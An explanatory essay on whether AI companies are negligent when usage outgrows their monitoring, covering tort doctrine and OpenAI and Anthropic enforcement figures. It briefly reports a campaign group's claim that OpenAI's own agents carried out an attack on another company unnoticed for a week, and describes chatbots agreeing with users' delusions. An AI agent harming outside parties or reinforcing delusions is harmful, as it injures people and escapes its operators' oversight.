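# Is it negligent to deploy AI at a scale the developer cannot monitor?

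## What would it mean to call unmonitored deployment negligent?

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which injured people can sue for compensation. It occurs when someone who owes a duty of care fails to take reasonable care and causes harm as a result. It covers most accidents, from car crashes to botched surgery, and applies to companies that run artificial intelligence services as it does to everyone else. These companies monitor their systems by checking how people use them and what the systems do, then acting on what they find. Software does most of the checking, and people read some of what it flags. US courts have not settled whether a company is negligent if it serves more people than it can monitor.

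Suppose a chatbot company's users hold 10 million conversations a day. Software screens them all and flags one in a thousand to signal that the conversation or account may need review. The company employs just enough reviewers to read the resulting 10,000 flags a day. Over the next year, the number of users and conversations doubles, but the review team stays the same size. The software now raises 20,000 flags a day, and the reviewers still read 10,000. After a month, 300,000 flags are unread.

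The company has outgrown its monitoring capacity, the volume of use that its software, reviewers and response staff can handle in a given time. Its coverage, the share of use that passes through a given check, is still 100 percent for automated screening but has halved for human review, from 0.1 percent of conversations to 0.05 percent. As far as anyone knows, no one has been harmed.

### The elements of negligence

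Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and harm. *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, requires the plaintiff (the person suing) to prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The instruction omits duty because the judge decides, as a question of law, whether a duty of care exists. The jury then decides whether the defendant breached it.

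The chatbot company has a duty if the law obliges it to take reasonable care toward the person who was hurt, whether a user or a stranger whom a user attacked. It breached that duty if a reasonably careful company would not have let the backlog grow. The legal scholar Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, stresses that this standard is objective. A developer is not excused because it didn't know about a common technique, or because it matched its competitors when the whole industry takes too few precautions. Courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss it would prevent, a test called the Hand formula. Causation depends on whether a bigger team would have prevented the harm, which is the injury itself.

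Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care, so the number of reviewers it had would not affect the verdict, though it could be central to a negligence suit. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, but that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

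The usual economic argument for strict liability is that it makes the party who knows most about a danger either use that knowledge to prevent harm or pay for the harm. Choi objects that AI developers may not know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost, in which case strict liability would only punish them. This objection seems weaker for monitoring, since only the company can count its unread flags. Negligence is still the default rule, though, and the rest of the inquiry depends on it.

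### How a company monitors a hosted service

In a hosted service, the model runs on computers that the company controls, so every message passes through them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describe the two companies' procedures, which are similar.

Developers screen content first. OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort content into types, such as harmless and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its model Claude, and several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. They have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models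 read and write, without using too much computing power or blocking innocent requests.

Anthropic's system can take some actions immediately, without a human. It can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model away from writing malware, for instance, and in a few kinds of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, is visible only across many exchanges. To detect it, Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for suspicious accounts.

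Human reviewers at OpenAI then examine the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They dismiss it, find a violation, or escalate it for closer study. OpenAI's description suggests that staff assess every flagged conversation, but it gives no figures. An older page, Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes a more selective process in which the company ranks and queues human reviews, and uses them to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. Under that process, staff may leave some flags unread by design, which matters if a plaintiff later cites an unread flag as evidence of carelessness.

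The action taken against an account depends on what the reviewers find. Anthropic issues warnings and, in severe cases, closes accounts. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to block new ones, and the user can appeal. In November 2026, OpenAI added milder steps for people who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualizes children, as part of the measures in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that these users now see a warning screen and lose access for 24 hours, and that repeat offenders risk permanent removal.

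OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases in more depth, scores the risk against structured criteria, and, as a last step, notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI published no baseline for comparison, so the number could reflect careful filtering or a team that got to only the first cases in its queue.

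None of this works for a model whose weights the developer has published. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on a private machine. The developer never receives those users' prompts, so it cannot screen them or suspend an account, however much it spends on staff, and it cannot recall the copies. A firm that hosts such a model for customers can still monitor its own service. A negligence claim against the original developer would have to rest on earlier conduct, such as publishing the model without testing how people might misuse it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a case in which a company releases a system without careful evaluation or reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm.

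### Three kinds of failure

Monitoring of a hosted service can fail in three ways. In a detection failure, the software never flags a harmful use. In a review failure, the software flags it but nobody reads the flag in time. In a response failure, somebody reads the flag but does not act properly.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a large-scale detection failure. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place, and more reviewers running the same searches would not have helped.

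The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a review failure, in which a tiny group could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI itself calls the staff who review users planning to hurt others "a small team". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* covers a response failure. It quotes the apology that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police to an account the company had already banned. The decision not to alert them is now at issue in court.

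Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer missed a problem or saw it and failed to act. In September 2025, the campaign group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, drew harmful answers out of ChatGPT, and sent OpenAI the 20 worst through its reporting form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Either nobody read the 19 reports or somebody read them and did nothing. A test by Common Sense Media, a child-safety organization, is similarly ambiguous. ChatGPT's alerts to parents went off twice across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Its parental alerts depend on both software and human reviewers, so a missing alert could be due to either.

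A company can also turn one kind of failure into another. In the earlier example, the software raises 20,000 flags and reviewers can read only 10,000, so leaving the queue alone produces review failures. The company could clear the backlog by making the software less sensitive, so that it flags one conversation in two thousand, but any harmful conversation it no longer flags would become a detection failure. Or it could halve the time reviewers spend on each flag, but they would then misjudge more of what they read. A court that looked only at the backlog would miss both the detection failures and the misjudgments.

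A fixed headcount doesn't prove that monitoring has got worse, either. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partner companies, OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images flagged 48 percent fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. A gain of that size would cut the chatbot company's 20,000 daily flags to 10,400, and the old team could almost keep up. It is much less certain that software can do as well with threats or despair, since OpenAI acknowledges that some risks appear only as a pattern across one long conversation or several conversations.

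### Three readings of the question

Calling under-monitored deployment negligent can mean three things: that it breaches reasonable care even before anyone gets hurt, that it makes the company liable once somebody does, or that a regulator can punish the company even if nobody is injured. People who argue about AI companies switch between these meanings, but one claim can be true when another is false.

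The classic American text on breach before injury is Cardozo's (1928) opinion in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*. In 1924 a railway guard in New York pushed a man aboard a moving train, and the man dropped a parcel of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, which struck a passenger named Helen Palsgraf. She lost her case because, Cardozo reasoned, nothing about the parcel had suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, and "proof of negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." He was willing to call speeding through a crowded street negligent, and wrongful in the sense of "unsocial", but held that negligence becomes a tort only when it violates the right of a particular person.

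Judge William Andrews, who dissented from Cardozo's opinion, took a wider view of negligence. He thought people who drive recklessly down Broadway are negligent and wrong the public at large, whether they hit an oncoming car or miss it by an inch. This is about the strongest support in the case for the breach-before-injury reading. But Andrews also required an injury caused by the negligence before anyone could recover damages. Under either opinion, the chatbot company with 300,000 unread flags and no victim owes no damages.

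The reason is that damages compensate for a loss. Without a loss, there is no sum to award and no one with a better claim to it than anyone else. A tort plaintiff sues over a wrong done to them personally, while the state handles offenses against the public. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing. The driver may get a traffic ticket, but no court will find them liable in negligence.

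Canadian gamblers tried to avoid this problem by asking for the defendant's gains instead of compensation for their own losses. They sued the corporation that approves video lottery terminals in Newfoundland and Labrador, alleging that the machines were dangerous. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020) records that their class action could not go forward. The majority held that creating a risk is not by itself a wrong that entitles anyone to the profits. The same reasoning would defeat a suit for the profits an AI company earned by growing faster than its review team.

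The injury must also be of a kind that courts recognize, such as bodily harm or property damage. Choi notes that courts often reject claims for emotional distress with no physical component, although they have relaxed this somewhat. They also often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. A user who spends weeks in a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, and then recovers, may therefore have a weak claim even though the harm was serious.

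Liability after an injury is the sense of "negligent" that can win a plaintiff damages, and unread flags are evidence for it. But the plaintiff must also show a more than 50 percent chance that proper monitoring would have prevented the injury. Suppose the evidence shows an 80 percent chance that a full-sized team would have read the flag in time, and a 60 percent chance that a ban or a call to the police would then have prevented the harm. The combined chance is 48 percent, so the claim narrowly fails, however careless the company was. In a response failure, someone did read the conversation, so the plaintiff only has to prove the second step. In a detection failure, the plaintiff must prove both steps and also that reasonable software would have raised a flag.

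A company that has injured no one can be punished under statutes and regulations, but not under negligence law. van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish three tools: a legislature or agency can require safety practices in advance, a regulator can fine a company that ignores them, and a court can award damages if harm occurs. The first two can be used before anyone is hurt. To act against the chatbot company today, an official would therefore need a rule that it had broken, such as a required level of monitoring or a ban on misleading the public about safety. Officials are already investigating outside any tort suit. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a multistate investigation of OpenAI over possible harm to users, which included a subpoena. A monitoring rule would also strengthen later claims by injured people, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even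 conclusive evidence of negligence.

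## How far does the use of AI outrun the monitoring of it?

To judge whether a real company resembles the one with 300,000 unread flags, a court would ask how much people use its service, how many flags its software raises, and how many of those flags its staff read. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results of their monitoring, such as how many accounts they close and how many reports they make to the authorities, and OpenAI also announces its user totals. But neither company gives a count of flags or reviewers on its main transparency pages, so outsiders can only estimate the gap between use and monitoring.

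### The number of users

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, OpenAI said at a press briefing, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The total had been 900 million in February. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, gives a figure of 200 million for August 2024, so the total grew sixfold in a little over two years. If each user talks to ChatGPT as much as before, a team reading conversations would also have had to grow sixfold to keep reading the same share.

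Few companies have had so little time to build monitoring for so many users. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about the accounts it closes. The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) cover January to June 2026. The table compares them with the company's updates of January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

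| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, to about 63,000 a day. At that rate, software probably makes most of the decisions, or people make them very quickly, or a single decision often closes many linked accounts. The company's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

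Anthropic has also broadened its description of bans. In August 2025, it described them as enforcement of its usage policy, which deals with harmful use. By January 2026, the description also covered its terms of service and its list of supported countries, so the total may now include people who sign up from an unsupported country as well as people who write malware. This change can't explain the latest jump, because Anthropic used the broader description in both periods.

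Appeals stayed at about 3.5 percent of bans, but the share that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have been banning more innocent users as it banned more people overall, or it may have become more willing to reinstate people. Either way, appeals reveal only wrongful bans, because a user whose harmful conversation went unnoticed has no reason to complain.

OpenAI's main page, *Trust & transparency*, has no totals for bans or appeals, and Anthropic's has no user total. Readers therefore cannot calculate from these pages what share of either company's users loses an account.

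### Reports to the authorities

Both companies publish the number of reports they make to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house that passes reports of child sexual abuse to police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. It made 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI says it may send several reports about the same user or image, and that it files supplements when it learns more about a serious case, so these figures are not counts of offenders.

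Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child.

Google publishes its total number of reports to NCMEC but, according to Briefly, does not say how many involve AI. A company-wide total from Meta or xAI would be equally hard to interpret, because their assistants operate inside social networks that generate their own reports. Character.AI's main product is chatbot characters, so its total would be a better guide to AI use.

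Much less is public about referrals to the police. Rijo points out that OpenAI reported more than 200 in a quarter but gave no breakdown by country or outcome. OpenAI did link to a news report about one case. It had given the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Until such cases end, the number of referrals is little evidence of their accuracy.

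According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported at least two Claude conversations to police in a six-week period and has published no threshold for doing so.

Governments sent OpenAI 794 requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. The increase reflects police interest in ChatGPT records and does not directly measure how well the company monitors its users.

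Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures, such as bans or referrals by country.

### Automated coverage and human review

Software can check nearly everything of a given type. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI stated that it scanned for child abuse material in every image and video people uploaded to its consumer services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that scan users' interactions with Claude for violations in real time.

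OpenAI's claim of complete coverage applied to images and video. For text, OpenAI said its moderation model ran on shared conversations and customized versions of ChatGPT, but gave no figure for private conversations. Anthropic compares uploaded images with known abuse material on its "first-party" products, meaning those it runs itself. It does not say what happens to images that reach Claude through another company's product.

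Human coverage is far lower, and outsiders can't calculate it. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report that findings of violations that could lead to someone losing an account typically came from manual review, and that a human agent reviewed appeals. In August 2024, ChatGPT had about a sixth as many users as it has now. If OpenAI still works this way, its reviewers probably have a much larger workload than they did then. If it has automated the decisions, people now check a smaller share of them.

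OpenAI describes the staff who review threats against others as "a small team", which could mean a dozen people or several hundred. The company also seems slow to deal with reports from users. In CCDH's test of 20 reports, OpenAI replied once, after seven days, and did not indicate which report it was answering.

European law may eventually provide better numbers. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their automated tools and human moderation resources. Companies fill in standard templates, which include the median time they take to act. This is closer to what a court would need, since review fails when it happens too late. But half of all cases take longer than the median, and some of those delays could be long.

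The European figures are also narrow. Anthropic's report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law. OpenAI publishes a count of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature, which averaged about 185.6 million a month in the six months to September 2026. OpenAI warns in *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* that nobody should rely on the count for other purposes.

### How many users are in distress?

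OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best evidence of how much there is to monitor. The company estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

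To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the signs, asked outside clinicians to review them, and then looked for the signs in real ChatGPT conversations. It called the result an initial analysis. Conversations with these signs are so rare that a small change in method could alter the figures substantially. A person can also show signs of more than one problem, so adding the categories together would count some people twice.

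When ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted shares of 0.15% and 0.07% into 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. If the same shares held for today's 1.2 billion users, the numbers would be 1.8 million and 840,000 a week.

OpenAI's estimates may not have held. The company expected them to change as its methods and users changed, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. OpenAI's later post, *Update on mental health related work*, describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests measure how well the model responds, not how many users are in trouble.

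Software would flag more people than are at risk. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the 1.8 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.6 million people and wrongly flag about 12 million. Fewer than one in eight of the flagged users would show the signs, and reviewers would have to look at all 13.6 million to find them. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

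No "small team" could read that many conversations in a week. But OpenAI protects these users mainly by training the model to respond safely and point people to crisis helplines, and by moving some sensitive conversations to safer models, so it would be unfair to treat all the conversations as a backlog for reviewers. The 200 police referrals don't measure this work, because they concern violence against others.

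The quality of the automatic response therefore matters more here than the size of the team. According to OpenAI's automated grading in October 2025, the company's new model behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate for the 1.2 million users in ordinary use should be lower than 9 percent. Clinicians who graded the model's answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a larger team of reviewers would presumably disagree about many of the same cases.

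### Agents, business customers and internal use

Most of these figures concern people chatting with a model. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, creates much more to check. One that acts every ten seconds for eight hours takes 2,880 actions in response to a single request. If software flagged one action in a thousand, each run would raise about three flags, and the agent might finish before anyone read one. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitoring is getting more difficult as the systems change.

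Business customers can limit what a developer is able to monitor. Some have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Software can still check each message as it passes through, but a reviewer who receives a flag the next day may have no conversation to read, and investigators can't search past exchanges for a pattern. Automated screening could therefore cover every message while human review is close to impossible. OpenAI had more than two million business customers by the end of July 2026, according to 문, but this total does not show how many have such agreements.

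AI companies also use their own models, and counts of customers or banned accounts do not include that use. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigns against OpenAI's corporate plans, states in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) that OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were behind an attack on another company. In such a case, the developer has no outside user to warn or ban.

### What a rise in reports means

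OpenAI's reports to NCMEC increased 79-fold between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. User growth explains only a small part of this, since ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025. Abuse may have become more common among users, or OpenAI may have become better at finding it. People can also upload more kinds of material than before. The total alone is not enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

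Anthropic's figures allow a slightly better guess. The company reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when it described only a search for known images. In the second half, it also mentioned classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005. Better detection probably explains some of that rise. But in the first half of 2026, matches with known images alone produced 12,614 reports, so the new classifier can't explain all of the latest increase. The comparison is rough because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

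The number of police referrals depends on where a company sets its threshold. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Software had flagged the account, but the people who reviewed it saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. Referrals would therefore rise even if users made the same threats as before. O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, so no count of bans or referrals would have included it.

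Case studies have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams and other misuse in detail, but it includes only cases that the company's investigators found.

A company could estimate how many harmful conversations its software misses by having reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. If the earlier company, with 10 million conversations a day, found 20 harmful ones among 100,000 unflagged conversations, it could infer that its software was missing about 2,000 a day. By repeating the exercise, it could see whether missed cases fell as reports rose. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such an estimate on its main transparency page.

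## Does an AI developer have a duty to monitor?

A company that never samples the conversations its monitoring software didn't flag can't know how many harmful ones the software missed. A court could find this negligent only if it first decided that the company owed a duty of care to the person who was hurt. People generally have a legal duty to take care not to create unreasonable risks for others, but they need not protect strangers from risks they did not create.

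*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) illustrates the rule with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander who sees the car coming doesn't have to do anything. The same is true of the expert swimmer in a well-known textbook example, who sits on a dock with a boat and a rope at hand and watches a man drown.

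The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow but may reject. Under section 7 of its third Restatement of tort law, people ordinarily have a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Under section 37, people whose conduct has not created a risk have no duty unless one of several exceptions applies. An AI company could fall under either section, depending on how a court describes the company's conduct.

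### Act or omission

The conduct of the company with 300,000 unread flags can accurately be described either as an omission, because it failed to watch its users, or as an act, because it ran a risky service without the checks it needed.

Abraham and Kendrick think the distinction between acting and failing to act fails even in the textbook cases. A driver who hits a pedestrian because he didn't brake has failed to act, yet courts treat the case as careless driving. Courts treat a landlord's duty to secure an apartment building against robbers as exceptional, although the landlord, like the driver, only has to anticipate a risk and take precautions against what other people may do. A separate opinion in the Wisconsin case *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance* interprets the third Restatement similarly. On that reading, if someone's entire course of conduct has created a risk of physical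 harm, carelessness within it counts as negligence "by act or omission alike".

On this approach, reading flags is part of running a chatbot, just as braking is part of driving. This fits a hosted model well, because the company produces every reply on its own computers and can suspend an account, restrict a feature or stop taking new users. A bystander, by contrast, has no activity to stop. Peck (2022), in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, observes that a product connected to its maker for updates and real-time monitoring never really leaves the maker's hands. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, so its later failure to monitor the model looks much more like an omission.

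But almost any omission can be redescribed as a badly run activity. A telephone company runs a service that criminals use, and hardly anyone thinks it must listen to their calls. A chatbot differs from a telephone because it can add to the danger. If a chatbot spends weeks agreeing with a man that his neighbors are poisoning him, and he then attacks one of them, the developer's product helped create the risk, so the developer resembles the driver. If the man had planned the attack alone and mentioned it while asking for a recipe, the developer would be closer to a bystander who overheard him. If the chatbot helped him choose a weapon, the answer might depend on how easily he could have found the same help elsewhere.

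The company can't tell which conversations involve a danger the model created until it has checked them, so a duty to look for those dangers would require it to screen even the conversations in which the model did nothing wrong. The argument for describing the company's conduct as an act is therefore stronger when it fails to run automated screening across the whole service than when it fails to rescue one particular stranger.

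Some work on AI liability supports starting from section 7. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, because it governs every activity that poses foreseeable risks of injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. However, not every state presumes a duty. In Arizona, plaintiffs in every negligence case must prove a duty based on a special relationship or public policy, and courts don't consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding if a duty exists.

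The usual limits on claims for financial loss and emotional distress also apply to AI. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a model talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe distress, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would owe no duty of care under current doctrine, however careless it had been. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

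A company that was not careless at the start may still have to act later. If a car stalls through no fault of the driver, the driver must take reasonable care to protect oncoming traffic. Likewise, a developer that tested a model properly before release could have a duty to deal with a danger it discovers afterward. A Jotwell review of legal scholarship reports that 32 US jurisdictions have adopted this "continuing-risk" rule but that few cases apply it. A plaintiff suing an AI company would therefore have little precedent to rely on.

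### Special relationships

Plaintiffs who can't show that the company created the danger need an exception to the no-duty rule. The best known is a special relationship, either with the victim, as a school has with its students, or with the dangerous person, as a jailer has with a prisoner.

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They did, but decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents,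 and in October Poddar killed her.

The court had to decide whether these allegations could support a claim. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

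The campus police had no such duty. They knew about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. Knowledge of a danger was therefore not enough to create a duty, which is a problem for the argument that an AI company has one simply because it stores its users' threats.

A court could compare an AI developer to a therapist, since people confide in chatbots and the developer can read what they write and close their accounts. But a therapist takes on patients one at a time and is trained to assess them. OpenAI's staff have never met most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and most of those users aren't looking for treatment. The comparison seems more plausible for an app sold as a therapist or companion than for a general assistant.

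Even if a court accepted the comparison, *Tarasoff* would support a duty to respond more clearly than a duty to monitor. Poddar's psychologist had already heard the threat and believed it. A company whose staff read a threat, judge it serious and do nothing is in a similar position. If software flagged the threat but no one read it, the plaintiff must argue that the company should have recognized the danger anyway. If the software never flagged it, the plaintiff must also argue that the company should have searched for it, though *Tarasoff* did not require therapists to look for dangerous people among those who had told them nothing.

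One of the judges, Stanley Mosk, objected to "should determine". He agreed with the result only because the therapists had in fact predicted the killing. He argued that psychiatrists could not reliably forecast violence, so there was no professional standard for a therapist to fall short of. Under Mosk's rule, an AI company would have no *Tarasoff* duty over flags that nobody had read.

Psychiatrists had told the court that their predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The majority replied that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings, and that therapists need only use the ordinary skill of their profession, so a therapist is not negligent merely for judging wrongly. OpenAI could say the same of the reviewers who saw no imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

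The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to a mass service, because one therapist's unnecessary warnings affect a few people, while even a low error rate in ChatGPT's software would affect millions. The court said therapists should not routinely disclose threats, because patients carry out few of them. For a chatbot company, this suggests a duty to have someone assess serious flags and report to the police only when needed to avert danger. The loss of privacy would still be considerable.

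The argument for a duty may be stronger when the person in danger is the user, who deals directly with the company. The victim in *Tarasoff* was a stranger to the therapist. *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2015), an article on the law of connected products, predicts that subscriptions and online terms will create new special relationships between companies and their customers. It also raises the possibility that a company that profits from customers' data must use that data to prevent imminent harm that only it can predict. No settled rule requires this yet, and the parties to the current lawsuits against OpenAI disagree about what the company owes its users.

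### Safety tasks taken on voluntarily

Companies that start monitoring voluntarily may acquire a duty to do it properly. According to Abraham and Kendrick, anyone who takes on a service that protects others must use reasonable care if somebody relies on the service, or if carelessness would leave the victim worse off than having no service at all. One of their examples is a school that supplies crossing guards and then fails to send them.

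In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a leading case, a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark and a barge ran aground, damaging its cargo. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, to discover any failure, and to either repair the light or warn that it was out.

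A developer that offers a safety feature comes close to having a duty to monitor its own monitoring. If it lets the feature's queue grow for a month, the feature is in effect not working. The developer would have to notice the backlog and clear it, or warn the people who depend on the feature. ChatGPT's alerts to parents are probably the best example. A parent who turns them on and stops checking a teenager's phone has relied on them, and the teenager may be less safe than if the alerts did not exist.

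Strangers will find this route much harder. A woman attacked by a ChatGPT user has probably never heard of OpenAI's reviewers, so she didn't rely on them. Careless reviewing also left her no worse off than no reviewing would have. She could try to show that someone else relied on the reviewing to protect her, such as a police force that stopped looking for threats because it expected OpenAI to pass them on, but that would be unusual.

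The duty also covers only the task the company has taken on. A company that undertakes to scan images for child abuse material has not undertaken to read private messages for signs of suicide. Under this rule, a company that promised little would have only a narrow duty, even if its service were more dangerous than a competitor's.

### Enabling someone else's wrongdoing

Under Section 19 of the third Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's misconduct. This gives strangers a more direct route to a claim, because it depends on what the company supplied and doesn't require the company to have a relationship with the attacker.

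In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the California Supreme Court rejected this because the station's own contest had created the risk. If an AI company argued that it had no duty to control its users, a plaintiff could reply that the company's own conduct had created the risk.

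The legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) warn that section 19 has a larger effect than it appears to. They read it together with section 34, which limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Ordinarily, a later crime might be a reason to hold only the criminal responsible. But if the defendant's conduct was careless because it made the crime likely, the crime is one of those risks, and section 34 does not limit the defendant's liability for it. According to *Proximity-Driven Liability*, Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement goes further here than courts do.

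Another California decision shows how reluctant courts can be to impose a duty of care. In *Modisette v. Apple*, a driver using Apple's FaceTime video service crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to stop drivers from using such functions but hadn't built it into the phone. In 2018, an appeals court held that Apple owed the family no duty. The judges thought that the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote, and that a duty would have had far-reaching consequences for a technology with wide benefits.

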